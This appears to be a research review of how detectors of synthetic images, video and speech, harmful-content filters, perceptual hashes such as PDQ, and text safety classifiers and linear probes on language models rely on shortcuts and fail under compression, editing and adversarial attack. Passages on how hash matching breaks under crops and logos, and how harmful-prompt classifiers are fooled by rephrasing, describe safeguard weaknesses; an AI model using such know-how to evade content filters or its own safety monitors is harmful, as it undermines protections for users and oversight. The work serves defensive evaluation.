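The table compares SpInShield's AUC with that of the best of nine existing detectors in each test. All the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, and the scores are averages over six other collections.

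| Test videos | Best existing detector | SpInShield |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.917 | 0.933 |
| Four kinds of change to temporal frequencies | 0.676 | 0.889 |
| Uploaded to a video platform and downloaded | 0.831 | 0.899 |
| Heavily recompressed | 0.754 | 0.833 |
| Adaptive white-box attack | 0.595 | 0.660 |

SpInShield's largest lead is in the second row, but those tests resemble its training, because both change the strength of temporal frequencies and keep the phase. Platform processing and recompression are more independent tests, where its lead is 7 or 8 points. Under an adaptive attack, where the attacker knows both the detector and its training method, SpInShield's AUC is closer to chance than to its AUC on unaltered videos.

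Further comparisons suggest that the training method itself causes much of the improvement. Without it, the same underlying network reached an AUC of 0.781 on unaltered videos. When the researchers replaced the learned changes with random ones of about the same size, the AUC under spectral changes fell from 0.889 to 0.784. A simpler remedy, smoothing the training videos over time, raised the scores of four other detectors by less than 4 points.

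The existing detectors' losses had little to do with how visible the changes were. Of the four kinds of spectral change, the one that altered the pictures least on a standard measure of perceived difference caused the greatest losses. But Gu and colleagues applied these changes directly to the face clips the detectors receive, so the second row does not show what would survive after the video is saved and compressed. Their tests also focus on face swaps and reenactments and leave out scenes generated entirely from text.

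### Silence as a shortcut for voice detectors

The best-documented shortcut in voice detection is the amount of silence at the start and end of a recording, which has little to do with frequencies. In ASVspoof 2019, a widely used benchmark, real recordings have more of this silence than fake ones. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann et al., 2021) explains that developers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train speech generators, and design the generators to produce none at the start or end.

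A small network trained only on the length of the silence at the start of each recording had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1 per cent. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Full-scale detectors also depended on silence. One trained on the original recordings had an EER of 7.4 per cent, which rose to 35.3 per cent on test recordings with the silence trimmed.

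More recent speech networks have not removed the problem. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, used WavLM, a network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. They left WavLM unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The table shows the EER in per cent for the fourth layer, which was the least affected.

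| Training recordings | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| With silence | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Without silence | 5.4 | 6.0 |

A classifier without access to the silence still had an error rate of only about 6 per cent, so the benchmark also contains other evidence of synthesis. But the 1.5 per cent figure greatly overstates how well the detector recognises synthetic speech.

Silence closely fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut because the cue fails when the data change. In ASVspoof 2019's main test set, the median silence at the start was 0.77 seconds for real recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. In In-the-Wild, a collection of public figures' voices, the medians were 0 seconds for real recordings and 0.24 seconds for fakes. A classifier using only silence had an EER of 49 to 58 per cent on In-the-Wild, which is no better than guessing.

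The direction is also reversed in FakeAVCeleb, a popular dataset of videos with sound. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) shows that every type of fake with synthetic audio in the dataset starts with a short silence. Detectors trained on these fakes learned to use the silence, while methods that learn only from real videos did not.

The length of a silence is an artifact of how people prepared the recordings, but the sound during it may be legitimate evidence of whether the speech is real. Müller and colleagues point out that a recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator may not imitate well.

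### What three speech detectors respond to

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) compared three detectors on ASVspoof 5, a newer benchmark. All three build on WavLM and differ in how they turn its features into a score. For each recording, the researchers calculated how much each moment raised or lowered the score relative to a baseline of average real speech. Three experts then listened to the most influential moments in 100 recordings and described what they heard.

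The detectors often flagged the same fake for different reasons. AASIST mostly responded to pauses and background noise, CA-MHFA to individual speech sounds such as a harsh "s", and SLS to word endings and gaps in the spectrum. Staněk and colleagues checked these descriptions by altering one cue at a time across the full test set. The table shows the EER in per cent.

| Change | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
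|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 1,000–1,600 Hz weakened to a tenth of its energy | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Pauses replaced inside the network | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Loud speech sounds smoothed inside the network | 17.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Dynamic-range compression | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

Weakening the frequency band reduced detection performance only slightly, which is evidence against heavy reliance on that band. But the band covers less than a tenth of the range up to 8,000 Hz and lies in the middle of the speech spectrum, so the test doesn't show whether detection relies on frequencies near the Nyquist limit.

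Dynamic-range compression harmed all three detectors more. It reduces the difference between loud and quiet moments, which also makes background noise more noticeable. Broadcasters and musicians use it routinely. With thresholds unchanged, the share of real speech flagged as fake rose from 4.1 to 8.4 per cent for AASIST, from 5.3 to 11.9 for CA-MHFA and from 4.0 to 9.8 for SLS. The share of fakes missed hardly changed. The detectors evidently associated flat loudness and audible noise with synthesis.

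The EER in the row for pauses greatly understates the failure. When the researchers replaced WavLM's features during pauses with something close to the average for pauses in real speech, AASIST's EER rose by only one point, but its scores shifted so far that it accepted 99.99 per cent of fakes at the original threshold. The EER changed little because AASIST still ranked most fakes above most real recordings, as in the earlier example in which compression halved every score.

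File compression caused most of the confident errors that the three detectors shared. The detectors labelled real speech as fake after heavy compression with codecs such as Opus and AMR, which is used for telephone calls. Many image detectors make the opposite mistake and treat JPEG compression as a sign that a picture is real. In both cases the detector responds to how software processed the file, but the direction of the error depends on the detector's training data.

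*Beyond Silence* (2024) also suggests that audio processing affects voice detectors. Among the changes tested in earlier work, MP3 compression and added white noise had the largest effects, and loudness normalisation had the smallest. Normalisation adjusts the volume of a whole recording, so it keeps the contrast between loud and quiet moments, which dynamic-range compression reduces.

### Do voice detectors rely on the highest frequencies?

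Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, divided the whole range up to 8,000 Hz into six bands and muted one at a time. Their recordings mix speech with a background sound, and either may be synthetic. The table shows the EER in per cent for two detectors, with only the lowest and highest bands included. One detector is built on XLS-R, a network trained on speech in many languages, and the other on Whisper, a speech recogniser.

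| Detector and fake part | Nothing muted | 0–800 Hz muted | 7,200–8,000 Hz muted |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, background | 9.5 | 12.8 | 26.2 |
| Whisper, background | 8.3 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| XLS-R, speech | 21.2 | 32.5 | 22.4 |
| Whisper, speech | 23.2 | 26.7 | 28.4 |

For synthetic background sounds, the band next to the Nyquist limit mattered most to both detectors and to two audio language models in the same study, resembling the results for many image detectors. For synthetic speech, the XLS-R detector relied mainly on the lowest band, which contains much of the voice's energy. The Whisper detector was most sensitive to the highest band, but its performance losses were smaller and more evenly spread across bands. The highest band was a misleading cue for the two language models, which detected fake speech slightly better without it.

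The results for speech are harder to interpret because most of the errors came from one generator that was missing from the training data. XLS-R's EER was 36.7 per cent on that generator's speech and below 5 per cent on fake speech from the two other sources. Muting a band reveals little about which cues a detector uses if it barely recognised the generator's speech before the muting.

The useful frequencies also depend on how the speech was made. Before large speech networks became standard, *Spoofing Attack Detection using the Non-linear Fusion of Sub-band Classifiers* (2020) described artefacts confined to particular bands. It used a separate classifier for each group of attacks, tuned to the bands containing that group's artefacts.

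Some researchers think voice detectors use high frequencies too little. *SONAR* (Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025) compared the energy between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz with the energy below 4,000 Hz. The correlation between the two was about 0.6 in real speech and near zero or negative in fakes. The paper's detector, also called SONAR, has a second branch that receives only fine, fast variations in the audio. The detector learns to expect the two branches to agree for real speech and disagree for fakes.

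Adding this to an existing detector lowered its EER on In-the-Wild from 10.5 per cent to an average of 6.8. Adding it to a stronger detector lowered the EER from 6.7 to an average of 5.8 on the same recordings, but raised it from 0.9 to 1.3 on one of the ASVspoof 2021 test sets. The second branch also contains another large speech network, so part of the gain may come from the extra capacity.

Hidekel and colleagues attribute the neglect of high frequencies to spectral bias, but spectral bias concerns the function a network computes, so it does not imply that a network will neglect high-pitched sound. The improvement on In-the-Wild is better evidence, because SONAR's training data did not come from that collection. A high-frequency cue that keeps working on new recordings is not a shortcut, but it is still fragile, because a telephone recording with 8,000 samples per second contains nothing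 above 4,000 Hz.

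## Do filters for harmful content have the same weakness?

Filters for harmful content classify an image by what it shows, whereas detectors of synthetic media classify it by how it was made, which may leave a trace in its frequencies. A violent scene can be a sharp photograph, a blurred frame from a security camera or an oil painting, so no single frequency pattern should identify violent images in general. The label also depends on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains and tests a filter under five safety policies with different categories, so the same image can count as harmful under one policy and harmless under another.

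An individual category could still have a spectral shortcut, as zebras did for ResNet-18. The larger risk comes from how developers collect training images. If the harmful images came from one website and the harmless ones from another, a filter could learn to tell the websites apart.

### Could a filter learn the source instead of the content?

Networks are very good at recognising which dataset an image came from. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large datasets an image belonged to. It was right 82 per cent of the time on full images, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 79 per cent when training and testing used only high frequencies, and 70 per cent when they used only low frequencies.

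File formats explain only part of this. High-frequency images still contain outlines, and outlines alone gave 73 per cent accuracy, so the collections also differ in what they show. Passing every image through an autoencoder, which may suppress traces of compression and resizing, only lowered accuracy to 77 per cent. The experiment did not involve harmful content, but it suggests that a filter trained on mismatched sources could use a cue in almost any frequency band.

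Some safety datasets avoid the mismatch. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) collected 10,146 images, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Both sources were searched with the same 158 keywords for unsafe content, and the results were labelled safe or unsafe by hand. About 36 per cent of the web images and 44 per cent of the AI-generated ones were unsafe. A filter that flagged all the AI-generated images and no others would be right 54 per cent of the time, while one that flagged nothing would be right 60 per cent of the time. *RWF-2000* (2019), a set of 2,000 clips for violence detection, takes both its violent and non-violent clips from surveillance footage on YouTube, and the share of violent clips is nearly the same at each resolution.

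Adding synthetic images can bring the problem back. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested their filter on 650 real images and 2,213 AI-generated ones. Many of the prompts they used to generate images were written to produce harmful pictures. In a training set built this way, AI-generated images could easily be more common among the harmful examples than among the harmless ones.

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) used an editing model to remove only the unsafe element, such as a weapon, from 1,510 unsafe images. This controls content unusually well, but it means that all the safe images and none of the unsafe ones have passed through the editing model. The editor works on latents, so its decoder probably leaves a trace across the whole picture. A filter trained only on these pairs could learn to treat that trace as a sign of safety.

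The group's results suggest that the filters did not rely heavily on the decoder's trace. The group added edited images to small training sets of 2 to 32 examples per class and tested the resulting filters on unedited images. Adding the edited images improved the filters' performance, which should not have happened if the filters were relying on the trace.

### What the robustness tests measured

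Qu and colleagues compared conventional filters with vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and reply in words. The table shows results for sexual content, the category that most of the filters cover. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns are based on real-world images in any category a filter covers. They show how many correct decisions stayed correct under random noise and under a white-box attack, each of which could change a pixel by only about 1 per cent of the brightness range.

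| Filter | Training images | F1, real | F1, AI-generated | Correct after noise (per cent) | Correct after attack (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 | 100 | 0 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 | 100 | 0 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | 100 | 0.1 |
| InstructBLIP | General | 0.796 | 0.757 | 99.5 | 47.2 |
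| LLaVA | General | 0.674 | 0.866 | 94.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4V | General | 0.866 | 0.827 | – | – |

The two filters known to have been trained on real images did worse on AI-generated ones, and the filter trained on AI-generated images did better on them. This is consistent with the filters depending on the source of their training data, but the cause need not be spectral. Among the errors, the researchers noticed many artistic pictures and grids of four or nine small pictures. They then made painted and tiled versions of 17 unsafe images that the filters had recognised, and accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the number of tiles increased. A painted style changes texture as well as appearance, and shrinking a picture to fit a tile moves its features to higher frequencies, so this test can't show whether the errors came from the change in spectrum or the change in appearance.

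The noise column is weak evidence of robustness, because random changes of 1 per cent are too faint to challenge most classifiers. The attack column shows that the conventional filters are extremely fragile, but an attacker could use any frequency, and Qu and colleagues did not report which ones the successful attacks changed. Training on AI-generated images did not make MultiHeaded more robust on them. Under a weaker, one-step attack, it kept 47 per cent of its correct decisions on those images, compared with 71 per cent on real ones.

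Fine-tuning LLaVA on UnsafeBench raised its average accuracy under noise and attacks from around 70 per cent to 95 per cent on test images from the same dataset. The fine-tuned model also scored 91 per cent on a separate set of AI-generated images. The comparison with conventional filters is not quite fair, because an attack on a vision-language model has to push it towards a particular written answer.

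*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) later tested NudeNet with stronger Gaussian noise. The detector's average confidence on generated images fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.68 at a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.51 at 0.10 and 0.25 at 0.15. Such noise obscures the finest detail first, so the small initial drop is mild evidence that NudeNet does not depend on very faint detail. But the test measures only overall robustness, and it uses confidence rather than accuracy.

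*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the labels on 59 per cent of the images, a filter called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5 per cent and a commercial moderation service on 89.2 per cent. The safety checker may have done poorly partly because its list of sensitive concepts is mostly sexual. The comparison measured accuracy on one kind of image and did not test robustness or frequencies.

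Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, found that simple edits also changed some decisions by all three commercial services they tested, but they measured overall robustness and did not isolate frequency bands.

The closest thing to a compression test of these filters comes from a related task, deciding whether a photograph is private. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) found that two vision-language models, LLaVA and Phi-3-V, withstood JPEG compression well, and that Phi-3-V was more sensitive to noise. Compression removes fine detail, so neither model can have relied heavily on that detail. It is unknown whether the same holds for detecting violence or nudity.

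### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates frequencies, so there is no direct evidence on whether filters for harmful images rely on spectral shortcuts. An experiment that removes frequency bands from images would help settle the question. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (2023) describes one on ImageNet that could serve as a template. It removed progressively more of the low or high frequencies from test images and measured accuracy overall and for each class. It also retrained networks on filtered images, since a network may fail on them only because it was never trained on any.

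A test of safety filters should include safe and unsafe images from each source, all saved in the same format. Researchers would remove one band at a time, record the change in score for each group, and ask people whether they could still recognise the harmful element. If people still recognised it but the filter no longer flagged it, the filter would depend on detail that people don't need.

That would show dependence but not its cause. To test whether the source of the training images was responsible, researchers could train one filter on the SafetyPairs images as they are and another on the same pairs with the unsafe originals passed through the editor's autoencoder. Both images in each of the second filter's pairs would then carry the autoencoder's trace. If the second filter did clearly better than the first on unedited images, the first had probably learned that trace.

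### Perceptual hashing keeps only low frequencies

Platforms also use perceptual hashing to find harmful images that someone has already identified. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. Software compares each upload's code with those of known images, such as child sexual abuse material. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, stresses that this comparison measures how similar the images are, not how similar their subjects are. Similar photographs may match even if they show two different hamburgers, and very different photographs should not match even if they show the same one.

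PDQ, a hash that Facebook released in 2019, discards high frequencies by design. It converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels and applies the same kind of cosine transform as JPEG. Of the 4,096 resulting wave strengths, it keeps a block of 16 × 16 at the low-frequency end. Each of these 256 values c becomes one bit:

bit = 1 if c > median of all 256 values, otherwise 0.

The distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. Unrelated images differ in about 128 bits, and PDQ's developers suggest treating a distance of 30 or less as a match.

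Each step in the cosine transform adds half a cycle, so the finest wave PDQ keeps has about 8 cycles across the picture. An image 1,024 pixels wide can hold up to 512. PDQ therefore discards the band from 28 to 56 cycles, which people relied on in the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues. PDQ can work without that band because it only has to tell one image from another, and the arrangement of broad light and dark areas is usually enough.

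JPEG compression and moderate shrinking mostly remove detail that the hash never used, so the hash changes little. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) gives this robustness as the reason for building hashes from low frequencies. Using the median also helps, because increasing the contrast multiplies all 256 values and their median by the same number, so no bit changes unless some pixels reach pure black or white.

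*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. When the file format was changed, 99.96 per cent of the images still matched, and about 95 per cent had exactly the same hash. Thumbnails 256 pixels long almost always matched, but many of those 64 pixels long did not.

PDQ was much less reliable when the layout changed. A large opaque logo in one corner caused it to miss just over half of the images at the suggested threshold. Cropping and rotation were worse, because they move the broad shapes that the hash records. Storing extra hashes for altered versions helps somewhat, but it slows searches and produces more false matches.

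Relying on low frequencies also does not guarantee protection against a deliberate attacker. Ofcom warns that precise changes to an image can prevent a match or create a false one. A hash this coarse may not distinguish a harmful image from a harmless edit that changes only a small symbol, and a content filter has to make that distinction.

### Text filters and classifiers of internal states

Text has no spatial frequencies. In research on text filters, "frequency" usually means how often a word occurs, and the nearest counterpart to a spectral shortcut is reliance on trigger words. The same applies to classifiers that read a language model's internal states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the numbers inside the model by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that check a model's output while the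 model is writing it.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal states of several language models to recognise harmful requests. The classifiers were above 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the training collections, but caught at most 43 per cent of harmful prompts from two other collections. A method that only counts words and short phrases was also more than 95 per cent accurate on most of the original collections, so high scores there do not require understanding meaning.

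The group then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly accepted only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless prompts. After the group reworded them, the classifiers accepted 83 to 100 per cent on the two collections tested, which shows that phrasing was a strong cue. Alarming words were another strong cue. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained them, such as how to kill a Python process.

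Other results are less bleak. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Filters that read the text itself vary widely. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of prompts with one such word and 10.6 per cent of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged none.

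Developers can address the cause in the training data, much as they do for images with aligned pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic that keeps as much of the sensitive vocabulary as possible. A word such as "malware" then appears in both harmful and harmless prompts, so it no longer predicts the label.

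## How well do detectors withstand ordinary editing and deliberate attack?

Most pictures pass through several programs before they reach a detector. A phone app may shrink them, an editor may crop them and a website may compress them. Researchers usually test this ordinary handling separately from deliberate attack, and a detector that withstands one may fail under the other.

### What one round of compression does

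Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, built a benchmark called AIGIBench. They retrained 11 detectors on images from two early generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on 25 sets of images, most from newer generators and face-swapping tools and two from social media and AI art sites. They then repeated the tests with three edits, applied separately to every image: saving it at JPEG quality 50, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4 brightness levels, and halving its size and enlarging it again. The table shows the percentage of fakes that eight of the detectors caught.

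| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG 50 | Noise | Halved and enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDetection | 71.5 | 33.0 | 58.7 | 66.6 |
| AIDE | 67.0 | 1.5 | 22.4 | 27.4 |
| FreqNet | 66.4 | 1.4 | 48.5 | 63.1 |
| SAFE | 63.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| LaDeDa | 54.9 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 46.6 |
| DFFreq | 51.9 | 0.1 | 32.2 | 41.9 |
| NPR | 41.9 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 34.3 |
| CNNDetection | 11.6 | 17.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

After compression, six of these eight detectors caught fewer than 2 per cent of fakes. Accuracy on real images rose for 10 of the 11 detectors and reached 100 per cent for five. The detectors were now labelling almost every image as real. Either mismatched training files or the loss of a genuine trace can produce this pattern.

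In some cases the threshold explained part of the failure. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, and guessing would score about 50 per cent here. After compression, LaDeDa scored 61.6 per cent and SAFE 48.7 per cent. A lower threshold would recover some of LaDeDa's detections but produce more false positives. SAFE ranked images no better than guessing would, so changing its threshold would not help it separate fakes from real images.

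Li, Yan and colleagues rate FreqNet, which analyses an image's spectrum, as one of the two most robust detectors, and suggest that working with frequencies makes it less sensitive to changes in pixels. But their average includes the unaltered images. FreqNet performed fairly well under noise and resizing but lost 98 per cent of its detections under compression. It also flagged a third of the unaltered real images, so its high detection rate is partly due to a tendency to flag any image.

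CLIPDetection kept nearly half of its detections after compression. It adds only a simple classifier to CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. CLIP's features were therefore not trained to find the traces of any generator, which may be why they held up better.

Preparing an image for a detector can also reduce the detector's accuracy. Networks usually need inputs of a fixed size, so software either resizes the image or crops a piece from it. When the researchers switched from resizing to cropping, SAFE's accuracy on real images rose from 63.3 to 96.8 per cent, while the share of fakes it caught fell only slightly, from 66.5 to 63.0 per cent. Resizing had made SAFE call real photographs fake, whereas compression made it call fakes real, so adjusting the threshold to correct one error would make the other worse.

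### Convincing images from the web

Even without added damage, ten of the 11 detectors caught at most 12 per cent of the images from AI art sites. The fakes in Chameleon, a test set from *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024), come from the same three sites. The group collected over 150,000 AI-generated images and had two people judge each one independently. They kept only the 11,170 that both people took for photographs and added 14,863 real photographs from Unsplash, a photography site.

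The group trained nine existing detectors on three different collections, and their accuracy on this set ranged from 54 to 61 per cent. A program that always answered "real" would be right 57 per cent of the time, and most of the detectors behaved much like that. One of them, Fusing, labelled more than 99.9 per cent of both the photographs and the fakes as real when trained on GenImage.

After training on GenImage, UnivFD, which AIGIBench calls CLIPDetection, caught 86 per cent of the fakes but also wrongly flagged 58 per cent of the photographs as fake. Its overall accuracy was 60 per cent, close to that of detectors that caught almost nothing. The group's own detector, AIDE, had the highest accuracy, at 66 per cent, but caught only 27 per cent of the fakes.

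Chameleon does not isolate the effect of editing, because its images also differ from the training data in their generators, in how artists adjusted those generators, and probably in how the websites processed the files. People found the fakes convincing, but this may matter less, since a convincing image can still carry a trace that people cannot see.

The same group ran a more controlled test on 16 older sets of images, compressing or blurring every image. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The headings of the blur columns give the width of the blur as a standard deviation.

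| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG 95 | JPEG 50 | Blur 1 | Blur 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 92.8 | 75.5 | 69.6 | 81.9 | 79.9 |
| PatchCraft | 89.3 | 72.5 | 67.8 | 76.0 | 72.3 |
| LNP | 83.8 | 53.6 | 52.9 | 67.9 | 62.7 |
| UnivFD | 78.4 | 74.1 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 61.2 |
| FreDect | 64.0 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 65.8 | 69.6 |

Light compression, at quality 95, caused most of the damage to the top three detectors. AIDE, whose training included some compressed and blurred images, still lost 17 points at quality 95, but only 6 more by quality 50.

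AIDE, PatchCraft and LNP all did better on the blurred images than on the lightly compressed ones. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces a wave halfway to the Nyquist limit to about 29 per cent of its strength and almost eliminates waves at the limit, while JPEG at quality 95 removes far less. Loss of fine detail therefore cannot fully explain the results. The detectors must have been responding to something about compression itself, such as its grid of blocks or an association between JPEG files and real photographs.

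FreDect, the frequency detector by Frank and colleagues, seems to improve when images are damaged, but this probably isn't a sign of robustness. Its accuracy on undamaged images was only 64 per cent, and on several diffusion models it was below 40 per cent, worse than guessing. Damage that makes its answers more random would raise those low scores towards 50 per cent.

### Do spectral inputs fail sooner?

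These detectors differ in so many ways that the tests cannot show whether using the spectrum makes a detector fragile. *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (Cunha, Sotomaior and colleagues, 2026) varied the input while keeping the network and training procedure the same. It used about 524,000 training images from MFFI, a collection of real and manipulated faces with more than 50 forgery techniques. The test set has a clean version and a degraded one, with the same images compressed, resized and blurred.

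The group gave each network one of seven inputs. One was the ordinary colour image. Four came from the Fourier transform of a greyscale version: the strengths of the waves, their phases, the strengths of the higher frequencies alone, and the complete spectrum as real and imaginary parts. The other two combined the colour image with spectral information. The table shows the average AUC over three runs for Xception, the convolutional network that did best on clean images. The last column, calculated from those scores, shows how much of Xception's advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) on clean images remained on degraded ones.

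| Input | Clean | Degraded | Advantage kept (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.884 | 0.609 | 28 |
| Colour image and strengths | 0.878 | 0.650 | 40 |
| Colour image, strengths, phases and high-frequency strengths | 0.865 | 0.609 | 30 |
| Phases | 0.802 | 0.573 | 24 |
| Complete spectrum | 0.790 | 0.608 | 37 |
| Strengths | 0.686 | 0.517 | 9 |
| High-frequency strengths | 0.674 | 0.501 | 1 |

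Performance fell the most with the colour image, by 0.275, but it had also started highest there. The two inputs with only wave strengths lost nearly all their advantage over guessing. The same happened with the other two convolutional networks, where these inputs ended between 0.50 and 0.53.

The complete spectrum held up better than the colour image by this measure, although its final score was about the same. It contains all the information in the greyscale picture, including the broad shapes, so it differs from that picture only in format. The fragile inputs kept the strengths of the waves but discarded their arrangement, as a detector built on a radial profile does.

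Adding spectral information to the colour image sometimes improved scores on degraded images. For each convolutional network, the better of the two combinations scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the colour image alone. But the worse combination lowered MobileNetV3's score from 0.594 to 0.548, so a developer could not rely on a gain without knowing in advance which combination to use.

The most robust detector in the comparison used no explicit spectral input. Cunha and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of DINOv3, a large network that had learned general visual features from unlabelled images, and left DINOv3 itself unchanged. The detector's AUC fell from 0.809 on clean images to 0.726 on degraded ones, so it kept 73 per cent of its advantage over chance. However, DINOv3 was the only pretrained network in the comparison, and the researchers tested it only on colour images.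 The result favours general visual features, but it does not show that those features avoid high frequencies.

DINOv3's lead is also smaller against published results. The MFFI paper reports 0.720 on the degraded images for an earlier detector, RFM, and 0.708 for Xception, which scored 0.609 in Cunha and colleagues' tests. How a network is trained can evidently matter as much as the form of its input.

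### Detectors built for damaged images

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams designed detectors for degraded images from the start. It attracted 337 participants and 57 final submissions. All the images showed faces, and the fakes came from face swaps and reenactments. The organisers supplied 1,000 training images with common kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, and let teams use other public datasets. The public test added less common changes, including black-and-white filters and faint overlays. The organisers then ran the leading detectors on a private test with one more forgery method and two more kinds of damage.

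The winner, ShallowReal, had an AUC of 0.922 on the public test and 0.917 on the private one. Its detector is a version of DINOv3 fine-tuned on randomly resized images. The runner-up scored 0.890 and 0.882. These results are much better than those in the MFFI comparison, but the images, forgeries and damage were different, so the gap does not measure how much the teams' methods helped.

The AntInternational team had the highest score on the public test, 0.923, but fell to 0.869 on the private one. It had trained its detector on greyscale images, salt-and-pepper noise and text overlays, which closely resemble the unusual changes in the public test. That training may not have prepared the detector for the new kinds of damage in the private test, though the new forgery method could also explain the drop. Another team, Hit Virlab, fell from 0.842 to 0.762.

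The challenge ranked detectors by AUC alone, partly to avoid problems with calibration on new data. The winner's AUC of 0.917 therefore does not show how many real photographs it would wrongly flag at a fixed threshold. Some images may also be too damaged for any method to classify reliably. *LOGER* (2026), which describes the runner-up, reports that the detector's main remaining failures were on severely damaged images, which retain little of the difference between real and fake.

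A companion challenge extended the test beyond faces. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected images from 42 generators and altered half of the test images with up to five transformations in a row, drawn from 36 kinds. They matched real and synthetic images in size, shape and JPEG quality, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the file format. They also scored altered and unaltered images separately, to show how much performance each detector loses when images are altered.

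Robust detectors can require a lot of computation. One entry to this challenge combined two networks with 7 billion parameters each and processed about 2.2 images per second on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, checking a million photographs on one processor would take more than five days.

### How far deliberate attacks spread

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured how seven detectors respond to deliberate attack. They started with 4,800 real and 19,200 AI-generated images, matched in file format and compression. The published versions of several detectors did poorly on these images, so the group retrained four of them. On unaltered images, the final seven had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.99, and three reached at least 0.95.

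The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8, 16 or 32 brightness levels. The two larger limits measurably alter the structure of the image, so the researchers do not call the changes imperceptible. In the white-box test, where the attacker had access to the detector's internals, a limit of 16 levels reduced every detector's AUC to 0.05 or less. An AUC near zero means that the detector rates almost every real image as more likely to be fake than almost every actual fake. This reversal is possible because the attack altered both real and fake images.

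Two detectors had AUCs of 0.99 on clean images, but both fell to 0.00 under attack. The size of the changes alone does not explain the damage. Random noise with the same limits reduced AUC by 10 to 16 per cent on average, while attacks made without access to the tested detector reduced it by 65 to 87 per cent. A detector can therefore pass a noise test and still fail badly under attack.

An attacker may not have access to the detector a platform uses, but an attack made for one detector can also fool another. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this for every pair of detectors. The table shows the AUC of four detectors, two based on CLIP and two convolutional networks, under the 16-level limit. The columns name the detectors' developers.

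| Detector the attack was made for | Ojha (CLIP) | Koutlis (CLIP) | Corvi (convolutional) | Wang (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ojha | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Koutlis | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Corvi | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Wang | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| The six other detectors together | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

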